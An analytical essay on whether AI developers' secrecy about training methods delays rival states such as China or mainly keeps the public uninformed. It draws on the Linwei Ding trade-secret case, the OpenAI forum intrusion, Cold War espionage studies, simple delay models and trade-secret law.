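# Does secrecy about AI training keep capabilities from rival states, or only from the public?

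## What developers withhold, and the argument that it does not stop rival states

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time. They publish a good deal about what their models can do but rather little about how they made them. One defence of this secrecy is that publishing the methods would help hostile or rival states, above all China, build equally capable models. Critics reply that such states learn what they need anyway, through spies, staff who change jobs, training on the models' answers, or their own research. They argue that secrecy mainly keeps this information from researchers, journalists, legislators and citizens, who have no such means of getting it.

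"AI secrets" can mean at least four things, and each gets out in a different way, so the dispute is easy to muddle. Telling them apart requires a short account of how a company makes a model.

### What goes into a model, and what can stay secret

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list data, algorithms and compute as three technical inputs to AI. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The algorithms include the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and the training procedure. The people who combine these inputs rely partly on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that comes from practice and that documents do not fully convey.

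Developers first design the model, deciding how many layers the network will have, which data to use and how many times to go over them. They then train it, which takes most of the compute. A language model is trained at first to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's numbers in whatever direction would have made the errors smaller. Developers then improve the result, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Finally, the company deploys the model, running many copies at once for its customers.

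*Training details* are the facts about how a developer made a particular model: its compute, data, architecture, training methods, cost and development dates. *Training secrecy* is a developer's choice not to publish them. A developer that makes this choice may guard the details well or badly. For example, a company can leave its methods out of its papers and still discuss them on a messaging service that a foreign intelligence agency reads.

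An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Insights overlap with training details, but some details, such as the date a training run ended, don't help a rival build models. A better way of cleaning data does, and it can be reused on later models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important insights are short. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise.

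*Model weights* are the numbers that a model has learned. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model without doing any research. A stolen insight doesn't give its new owner a working model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but it can improve every model the owner later trains. Some companies publish their weights, which the industry calls an open-weight release, and they can do so without publishing any training details.

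A company can also withhold a model's outputs. Rivals can use these for *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Outputs may include a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, which a developer can show, shorten or hide. A developer can also vary who gets access to outputs from the same weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 only for vetted partners who defend critical software. OpenAI took a similar step in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and at first let only selected businesses use its new model. A developer could prevent distillation completely by never letting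 anyone see an output, but then it would have nothing to sell.

### The turn to non-disclosure

The clearest turning point is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with RLHF. It gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, compute, data or method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It promised more technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

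Even the report's main technical result did not reveal how much compute GPT-4's training took. OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by fitting a curve to smaller models, some of which used a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve had the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. The published graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1.

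Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker about which reason came first. In an interview with Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*, he attributed the secrecy mainly to competition, because the company did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become a reason later, as models grew capable of serious harm. He gave the same answer at Stanford six weeks afterwards, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), when asked whether safety or money had driven the closure. He said capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the driver, but that it would be irresponsible to openly release a model that could set up and run a biological laboratory by itself.

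In 2023, the rivals OpenAI had in mind were companies. Its report lists proliferation among GPT-4's risks, but its stated reasons for withholding training details do not single out any foreign government. The geopolitical defence of secrecy was prominent by July 2024, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each published an essay on AI and American power. Altman wanted to keep the best AI from authoritarian states, and thought some sensitive code and training data might have to remain in the United States. Zuckerberg held that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the essays that year. In his reading, Altman believes that America can still keep Chinese intruders out, while Zuckerberg assumes that they are already inside. Chavez also notes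 that each position suits its author's business, since OpenAI sells access to models and Meta mostly uses them in other products.

Zuckerberg's argument was about weights, so anyone who applies it to training details has to show that it still holds. He has also had reservations about it himself. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models ...* that the company was releasing weights again.

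Developers still disclose some information about training. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers the models' abilities and risks, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private data sets and synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and in the one for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI ticks a box for more than a million hours of video, the highest of three bands. The equivalent for Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic (2026), gives the period in which the company's crawlers collected web pages and describes the sources in general terms. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. To calculate the training compute in FLOP, a reader would also need the type of chip, the length of the run and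 the share of time the chips were busy.

### The critics' argument

Set out as premises, the argument against training secrecy as a defence runs like this:

1. Several routes lead to the withheld knowledge: theft, staff who move, distillation, and *independent rediscovery*, which means reaching a withheld method by one's own research, with or without knowing that someone else has succeeded.
2. A well-resourced state can use these routes.
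3. It has the compute and the staff to act on what it learns.
4. Outside observers have no equivalent routes.
5. So training secrecy mostly keeps the public in the dark, and does much less to the state.

A *state adversary* here means a rival government with capable intelligence services, together with the companies it can direct or help. *Outside observers* are independent researchers, journalists, legislators and citizens who have only public information.

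This reasoning is much older than language models. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, reported on military secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller, a leading figure in the hydrogen bomb project, was a member. The task force thought classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years. It considered one year a more reasonable assumption, since others would learn the information "through independent discovery, clandestine disclosure or other means". It added that classification might work better against America's friends than against its potential enemies. The Soviet Union had learned of the wartime bomb project very quickly, and neither Britain nor China took long to develop hydrogen weapons, despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions.

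These are good cases for the critics, but the one-year and five-year figures are experienced people's guesses, not measurements. The task force also thought secrecy was worthwhile in one area, close to production, where the secrets are detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. Much of what an AI company withholds about training looks more like a manufacturing technique than a basic discovery, so a defender of training secrecy could cite the same report.

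The premises are not equally secure. The claims that several routes exist and that a state can use them show only what is possible. The conclusion requires more, because a route that takes three years may deliver a method that everyone has abandoned by then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's useful life as the time until someone else discovers it, and put it at weeks to years.

A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A state without them gains little from the recipe, but in that case the shortage of chips holds it back and secrecy adds little. A critic could therefore give up the premise about compute and staff and keep most of the conclusion. However, efficient methods are most useful to whoever is short of chips, as the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests.

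Outside observers have almost no equivalent routes. A newspaper cannot lawfully break into a company's servers. University researchers can distil models and rediscover methods, but seldom with a frontier company's compute, and most observers want to scrutinise these models rather than build their own.

The strong version of the conclusion is that secrecy does not delay a rival state at all. One well-documented case of a state adversary that had to wait for a capability because it lacked a withheld method would refute this. The weak version is that secrecy delays the state much less than it delays the public. This is far harder to refute, partly because some of it must be true. A foreign intelligence service can read whatever the public can, so it never has to learn a given fact later than the public does. The dispute over the weak version is therefore about how much shorter the state's delay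 is.

### Comparing the two delays

Settling how much takes a common measure. A state needs only one route to succeed, so what counts is the quickest:

state's delay = the shortest of its delays by theft, staff, distillation and rediscovery

The public has a different list:

public's delay = the shortest of its delays by publication, leak and a rival's publication

A route that never delivers the information has an infinite delay, so it can be ignored. For example, if a developer never publishes, the public has to wait for a leak or for a less secretive competitor to publish.

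Some invented numbers show how the measure behaves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that theft takes 24 months on average, the movement of staff 18, distillation 12 and rediscovery 9. Suppose also that the four are independent and that each delay follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of success in the coming month is the same however long the state has already waited. The chance that a route with an average of m months has still not delivered after t months is then e^(−t/m). The chance that none of the four has delivered is the product of four such terms, so the rates 1/m simply add up:

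expected first arrival = 1 / (1/24 + 1/18 + 1/12 + 1/9) ≈ 3.4 months

The expected arrival time of 3.4 months is well under half the average for rediscovery, the fastest single route, because when rediscovery is slow, one of the others may be quick. For the same reason, closing one route adds little delay. Perfect protection against theft, the aim of several proposals for guarding laboratories against states, would move the expected arrival from 3.4 months to 4.0. Stopping the loss of knowledge through staff as well would move it to 5.1. A company that also shut down distillation would still have only nine months on average, since it cannot stop other people from doing research.

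In practice, delays on the four routes are correlated. A technique that is hard to grasp slows down thieves, new recruits and rival researchers alike. This lengthens the expected wait, because when one route is slow, the others are more likely to be slow too. In the extreme case, where a single common factor scales all four delays by the same proportion, rediscovery always comes first and the expected wait is the full nine months. The correlation can also be negative, which shortens the expected wait to less than 3.4 months. For example, if a state that fails at hacking spends the money on recruiting, one route tends to be quick when another is slow.

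The example also somewhat favors the critics' argument, because exponential delays allow for success on the first day. Distillation cannot start until there are outputs to copy, and a stolen recipe still needs a training run. The time it takes knowledge to arrive is also different from the *lag*, which is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. If building and training took six months after the knowledge arrived, 3.4 months would become a lag of 9.4 months.

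It is also hard to compare how long secrecy delays rival states and the public, because they are often waiting for different things. A state can use distillation to gain a model's abilities without learning the method behind them, or steal the weights and have the finished model. The public can often rent the same model soon after its release without knowing what data it was trained on. Anyone comparing the two delays therefore has to specify whether they mean the delay in getting a capability or in learning a fact.

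### What a few months might be worth

Defenders of secrecy can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that delaying rival states by even a few months may matter, and that secrecy may stop weaker actors entirely.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to think a lead of months matters. As training gets cheaper, any given capability spreads to more actors, but the biggest spenders still discover new ones first. If a new capability is dangerous, the time between its discovery and its spread can be used to prepare defences, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

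A state that learns new methods late also needs more compute to get the same results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that is 3.4 months behind needs about a third more compute, and one that is nine months behind needs a little over twice as much. Neither delay would stop a large state, but both would hurt one that already has trouble buying chips. The Defense Science Board's task force warned that any technological lead is temporary unless each advance is followed by another, which also means that a developer who keeps advancing can turn a short delay into a lasting lead.

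The case for secrecy is probably stronger against weaker actors. A criminal group or a small state may have no spies in California and no research team that could rediscover a withheld method. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of a dangerous capability against the cost of acquiring it. Raising the cost deters those for whom the capability is barely worth acquiring, but only for a limited time, because costs keep falling. The model is stylised, and its examples are export controls and rules on cloud access, but withholding a method should raise the cost in much the same way. The higher cost presumably would not deter China, but it may deter smaller actors, and some secrets would help them a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that cheap techniques for improving a model after its main training could let a small team that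 lacks the resources to train its own model strengthen a publicly available one.

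## Theft and espionage: the documented cases and what they prove

The fullest public record of a theft of AI secrets comes from the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages of confidential files while preparing to start a company in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The trial judge has since thrown out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. The case therefore proves less than officials said in January, but it remains the best evidence of what a thief took from an AI company and what happened to the material afterward.

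### What Ding took, and for whom

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded the PDFs. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software looked for. In all, he moved more than 1,200 documents, or about 14,000 pages. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents, totalling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets.

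Ding was looking for a job at the time. A recruiter had put him in touch with six companies in China, with little result, before one contact led to a video call in May 2022 with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data security start-up. Ding made the first uploads that month. In June the start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and he spent the following winter in China, where he helped it court investors. By the end of May 2023, prosecutors alleged, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. It planned to sell software that makes thousands of AI chips work together as one machine. Ding didn't tell Google about either company while it was paying him.

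That November he pitched Zhisuan at an investors' day in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had taken a seven percent stake in the company. A Zhisuan document from the same week cited his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google noticed further uploads in early December. Ding denied having another job when an investigator called him in China. The investigator had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, then closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

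The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern the TPU, a chip Google designs for AI: its components, the machines that hold it, and the software that manages large groups of those machines. Two cover Google's systems for GPUs, the more common kind of AI chip, which Google buys from another company. The last two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

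All of these categories concern infrastructure, and none covers a model's architecture, its data, its weights or the way Google trained it. The case is therefore weak evidence about the value of withholding training details, since a developer could publish its whole training method and still keep its chip designs secret.

The files could still matter to a rival state. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work in step, and a company wastes money whenever chips sit idle because data hasn't reached them. A country that has trouble buying chips has even more reason to want the software that reduces this idle time.

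### One set of files, two outcomes in court

Prosecutors charged Ding twice over each category, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. For theft, they had to prove that he meant to benefit someone other than Google, and for espionage, that he intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. The jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts after about three hours.

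Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

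Ding did court Chinese state bodies, but most of the evidence for this comes from the autumn of 2023, and the thefts he was charged with had ended in April. In November he reported a promising meeting with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai. His pitch listed a state-owned supercomputer maker among prospective customers. Around the start of December he applied to a government talent programme and promised to help China gain world-class computing infrastructure. At a hearing, Chhabria told prosecutors that he could hardly infer Ding's intentions in April from Ding's conduct in the autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

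Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April and that nobody had told the jury to treat the download as another theft. Ding's lawyer said the government could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

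This makes the acquittal rather narrow. Chhabria did not find that Ding was unwilling to help the Chinese state. He had also ruled earlier that the law does not require state sponsorship, as Courthouse News reported, so the lack of an order from a Chinese official was not why the charge failed. But an official overreached in January by saying that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". According to the evidence, Ding stole for his own career and later looked for state customers.

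On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government may also appeal the acquittal, but it would face a demanding standard. It had not said whether it would appeal when Chhabria ruled, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

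On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities of the MiraclePlus group, under a 2022 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the grounds were that Ding had promoted his ability to replicate Google's technology in China and that MiraclePlus had funded him. A copy of the listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) shows that, for at least one of the funds, the sanctions block all property within US jurisdiction and forbid every transaction except the import of goods. Beijing protested strongly. Sanctions are an executive decision that the government can make without persuading a jury, and these add no evidence that anyone used the files.

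### Did anyone build anything with the files?

The documents Ding copied from Google apparently did not give anyone else its capabilities. Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened his copies after uploading them. Steve Novak, an expert witness, said it was "very implausible" that someone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents, though his opinion deserves some caution because he testified for the defence. According to the defence memorandum summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Judge Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground.

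He could have shared the files long before the FBI seized his devices, a day before his flight. By then the first files had been in his personal account for nineteen months, and he had spent much of that time in China. But he lacked an organisation able to use them. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. Several well-known Chinese investors turned down the earlier version of the project, and one of them complained that too many technical points were missing.

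Google's reliance on its own infrastructure may also have been an obstacle. One Chinese company that interviewed Ding worried that Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so tightly. Google's documents should also be harder to use elsewhere, since a design for software that manages TPUs is most useful to someone who has TPUs.

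None of this rules out a transfer by word of mouth. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. What he told the engineers is unknown. Employees can carry know-how to a rival firm without stealing files.

But if the same 2,425 pages had gone to a large Chinese chip designer with thousands of engineers, it could have compared Google's choices with its own and copied whatever was better. Ding's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a capable state could do with the files. The case is stronger evidence of how easy they were to steal. A mid-level engineer used a crude method to take them from one of the richest technology companies in the world, and the company learned the extent of the theft only after a tip.

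### OpenAI, Iran and Nvidia

The known theft that comes closest to training details happened at OpenAI and never reached a court. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's AI systems but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reported this in July 2024, relying on two people familiar with the incident.

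OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident alarmed some employees. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later disputed his description of its security.

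The intrusion is very weak evidence that China obtained training details. No prosecutor has charged anybody, and the only assessment of who did it comes from OpenAI itself. But the intrusion bears directly on whether secrecy delays states as long as it delays the public. The intruder could read the discussions immediately, while the public waited more than a year to learn of the intrusion and still doesn't know which details the hacker took. If a lone individual did this, an intelligence service presumably could have too, at least against OpenAI's security in early 2023.

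The Iranian case has less to do with AI. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three engineers in Silicon Valley with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and transferring some of them to Iran. The files reportedly dealt with the security and cryptography of processors, including the kind Google puts in its phones. Even if the indictment's allegations are all true, they concern chips for consumer devices and have no bearing on how anyone trains a frontier model. They would, however, add a second country to the record and show that a state without a frontier AI industry may also have people with access inside American firms.

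Chinese intelligence had targeted the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to reports in November 2026. Nvidia's board said that it had no reason to believe secrets had been compromised. The reports describe an attempt, and one would expect intelligence services to target the head of such a company. The board's statement is weaker than a finding that nothing was lost. A company often has no reason to suspect a theft because it has not noticed one, as Google's investigator had no reason to doubt Ding when he closed his file.

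### Why the known cases are a poor sample

On this record, theft looks like a minor route. One engineer failed to start a company, one hacker may have had no government behind him, and nobody has shown that a Chinese model exists because of stolen files. But these cases can't establish that theft is minor, because the public hears of a theft only if the victim notices it and then either tells someone or fails to keep it quiet. Prosecutors can bring a criminal case only if they also identify a suspect they can reach and are willing to show their evidence in open court.

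A competent spy would not pass the first of these. Ding passed them all, largely because he boasted to investors, on a stage in Beijing, that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. Google's monitoring had already led it to look into him once, and it had dropped the matter. An engineer who took the same files and said nothing would quite possibly still be working there. Chhabria called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

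The atomic spies of the 1940s show that a known case of espionage can stay hidden from the public for decades. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, confessed in 1950 and went to prison. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, also passed on designs. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet telegrams, but the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read them. The public learned about Hall in the 1990s.

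Known cases are weak evidence of how many thefts have occurred. If each theft has a chance d of becoming public, then n known cases suggest roughly n/d thefts in all. One known case would suggest two thefts if d is one half, but a hundred if d is one in a hundred. Nobody knows d, and it surely differs between a careless engineer and a foreign intelligence service. An absence of known cases would also be weak evidence that no thefts had occurred. If there had been twenty thefts, each with a five percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

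A lack of known thefts could mean that none succeeded, although critics of secrecy sometimes treat it as a sign that spies are everywhere. Anyone who counts both known thefts and the lack of them as evidence of widespread theft is no longer testing the claim.

The number of prosecutions depends on what prosecutors look for, so a large number would not settle the question either. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin under its China Initiative, most of which failed. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

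Prosecutions of state-owned companies, the defendants closest to a state adversary, have gone badly. The Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reports that a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua. Its Taiwanese co-defendant, United Microelectronics, had already pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, so the case established a theft but not the state firm's part in it. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the government dropped its case against Pangang Group, another state-owned enterprise, in July 2026 and gave up the right to bring the charges again. An acquittal or dismissal means that prosecutors lacked either enough evidence or the will to use it, so it is a poor guide to whether the company obtained the secrets.

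### What East Germany gained from spying

The filters don't apply when the thief's own files become available, which has happened at least once on a large scale. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its papers in 1990, but copies of a database survived on magnetic tape. The database listed reports from informants, including a great many on Western science and technology.

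The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the entries from 1970 to 1989 to test whether the spying raised East German productivity. They assigned the information to industrial sectors by its keywords, then compared the amount each sector received with the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany in that sector. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it roughly captures technology and organisation. If spying helped, East German sectors that received more stolen information for their size should have caught up more in the years that followed.

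Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average productivity gap between West and East Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been about six percentage points larger without the espionage. A relatively small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the gain, and sectors already close to the West German level gained the most. They also found signs that stolen information crowded out East Germany's own research.

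The result survived a wide range of checks, including controls for other ways technology could have crossed the border. But a study of past events can't entirely rule out that the service sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. And East German industry was still far behind at the end. Kristie Macrakis, a historian who studied the same service, concluded that an establishment built on pirated and cloned technology can never become a leader.

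Two of these findings seem to apply to AI. If information helps most where the recipient is already near the frontier, then China's AI companies are better placed to use it than most of East German industry was, because they have engineers who can judge a stolen document's value and the computers to test its ideas. The importance of a few good reports also fits AI, where some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. The volume of a theft is therefore a bad measure of its harm, and Ding's 14,000 pages may have been less useful than an afternoon's reading on OpenAI's forum.

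The figure of six percentage points, however, does not carry over to AI. It is an average over twenty years of spying on everything from chemicals to machine tools, in a planned economy that was bad at using new technology from any source. It also measures productivity, which does not show how many months a thief saves on a particular invention. An AI insight may be obsolete before its effect on productivity appears in the statistics. An East German factory with stolen drawings still had to make the product, whereas stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

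The crowding-out result could mean that theft helps its victims, because a state that grows used to copying may neglect the research it needs to overtake them. If so, perfect security at American laboratories would slow China at first but might later push it to do more of its own research. This is speculation, and so far there is little sign that Chinese AI companies have neglected research.

### The time that spies saved the Soviet bomb project

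The Soviet atomic bomb is a better comparison for judging delay, because historians have tried to estimate how much time espionage saved. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, whose design Fuchs and others had supplied. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet project by at least eighteen months. David Holloway, who had Soviet memoirs and documents that the committee lacked, thought in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

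Together these estimates put the time saved at roughly one and a half to three years. The Soviet crash programme ran for four years after Hiroshima. Without spies it would have taken five and a half to seven, so espionage shortened it by about 27% to 43%. The estimates all depend on judgements about a history that didn't happen, but they at least agree on the order of magnitude.

The Soviet Union had the stolen design of a working bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to make one. Much of that time went into obtaining uranium and building the reactor and plants to turn it into plutonium. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen data because they could not be sure it was genuine. Holloway records that a Soviet team found more than a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, later estimated that this saved about a year, which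 is a good part of the time saved by the whole spy network.

A state that has the recipe for training an AI model but lacks the chips is like a bomb project that has drawings but no plutonium. This supports the view that controlling hardware may delay a rival more than controlling information does. The information still has some value, though. RAND's researchers cited a rate at which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained eighteen months of progress would need only about a fifth as much compute for the same result. No known theft from an AI company has yielded nearly that much progress. To do so, a theft would have to include most of what the company had learned in that period, and the thief would have to understand it.

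The analogy with atomic espionage breaks down because methods for training language models go out of date faster than bomb designs. The design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still good enough in 1949, because a working bomb is enough to change a country's position. A four-year-old recipe for a language model would produce something that rivals already give away. To keep up, a state needs to keep stealing, which requires a permanent source inside the company and repeatedly exposes that source to discovery. A single theft might save months at most, although months may matter if the capability is dangerous enough.

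The Manhattan Project protected its secrets with guards, mail censorship and isolated sites, yet spies still got the central design out before the first bomb was used. AI companies mostly lack such protections, and leaving methods out of a technical report is a far weaker barrier. The Soviet case is therefore a reason to doubt that non-publication alone would delay a determined state for long, if that state has someone with access to those methods.

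## What researchers carry with them when they change employer or country

In Linwei Ding's view, knowledge, unlike documents, stops being confidential once a person has left the job. That is about half right as a statement of American law, but it better describes how AI methods spread, because much of what a laboratory's researchers know is never written down.

### What a researcher can take without files

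When a researcher leaves a frontier company with no files, the most valuable thing they still have is probably their memory of what failed. Papers mostly report ideas that worked, but many of a laboratory's experiments test ideas that didn't. Say a team has twenty candidate fixes for a fault in training, exactly one of them works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 weeks on average. Even without describing anything that worked, a new recruit who remembers that twelve of the fixes failed elsewhere can cut the average to 4.5 weeks, because only eight are left to test.

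The researcher also remembers roughly how much to adjust the model's numbers during training, in what proportions to mix the data, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Few people remember exact values, but a range is often enough because the new employer can narrow it with small tests. The researcher also knows which projects the old employer considers most promising, because everyone inside can see which ones get the chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, says the tacit knowledge that moves with a scholar includes a sense of which research questions are most useful.

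Nobody can memorise model weights, a data set or a large body of code, so taking those requires copying files. The source code for a frontier model runs to millions of lines, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. But a company with good engineers can write its own code, so stealing a code base mainly saves it labour, while hiring a well-informed researcher saves it experiments.

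The classic evidence that some knowledge travels only with people comes from lasers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found that no team had succeeded from published articles alone, and that every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI methods are probably easier to copy without such contact, since software is simpler to reproduce than a laser and a researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours. But training runs that cost many millions of dollars, and that few people have managed, probably still depend partly on knowledge that travels only with people.

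What researchers know when they leave also goes out of date, because they learn nothing more from the old employer unless former colleagues talk. General skill stays useful much longer than knowledge of a particular setting or a product plan.

### What the law protects

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a frontier model and the proprietary methods used to train it comfortably qualify, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. An engineer's general skill doesn't qualify, since otherwise nobody who had learned a trade at one company could practise it at another.

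Ding was wrong about the cases in between, because a specific trade secret remains a secret when someone carries it in memory. Knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, mentions research proving that a certain process will not work. So the recruit who crossed out those twelve fixes may have broken the law, but it is hard to see how the old employer would find out, because skipping an experiment leaves no trace.

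Proving that a rival used a trade secret is not much easier. In older cases, the evidence might be that a competitor suddenly started calling the plaintiff's customers, or sold a product with the same odd bugs. Language models rarely contain such clear signs of copying, and AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is poor evidence of theft. Beck Reed Riden point to a possible solution in *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a case about self-driving cars. A former executive's new company showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after he left, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The court accepted this as support for an injunction. The same argument would be hard to make against a large AI company that already employs hundreds of capable researchers.

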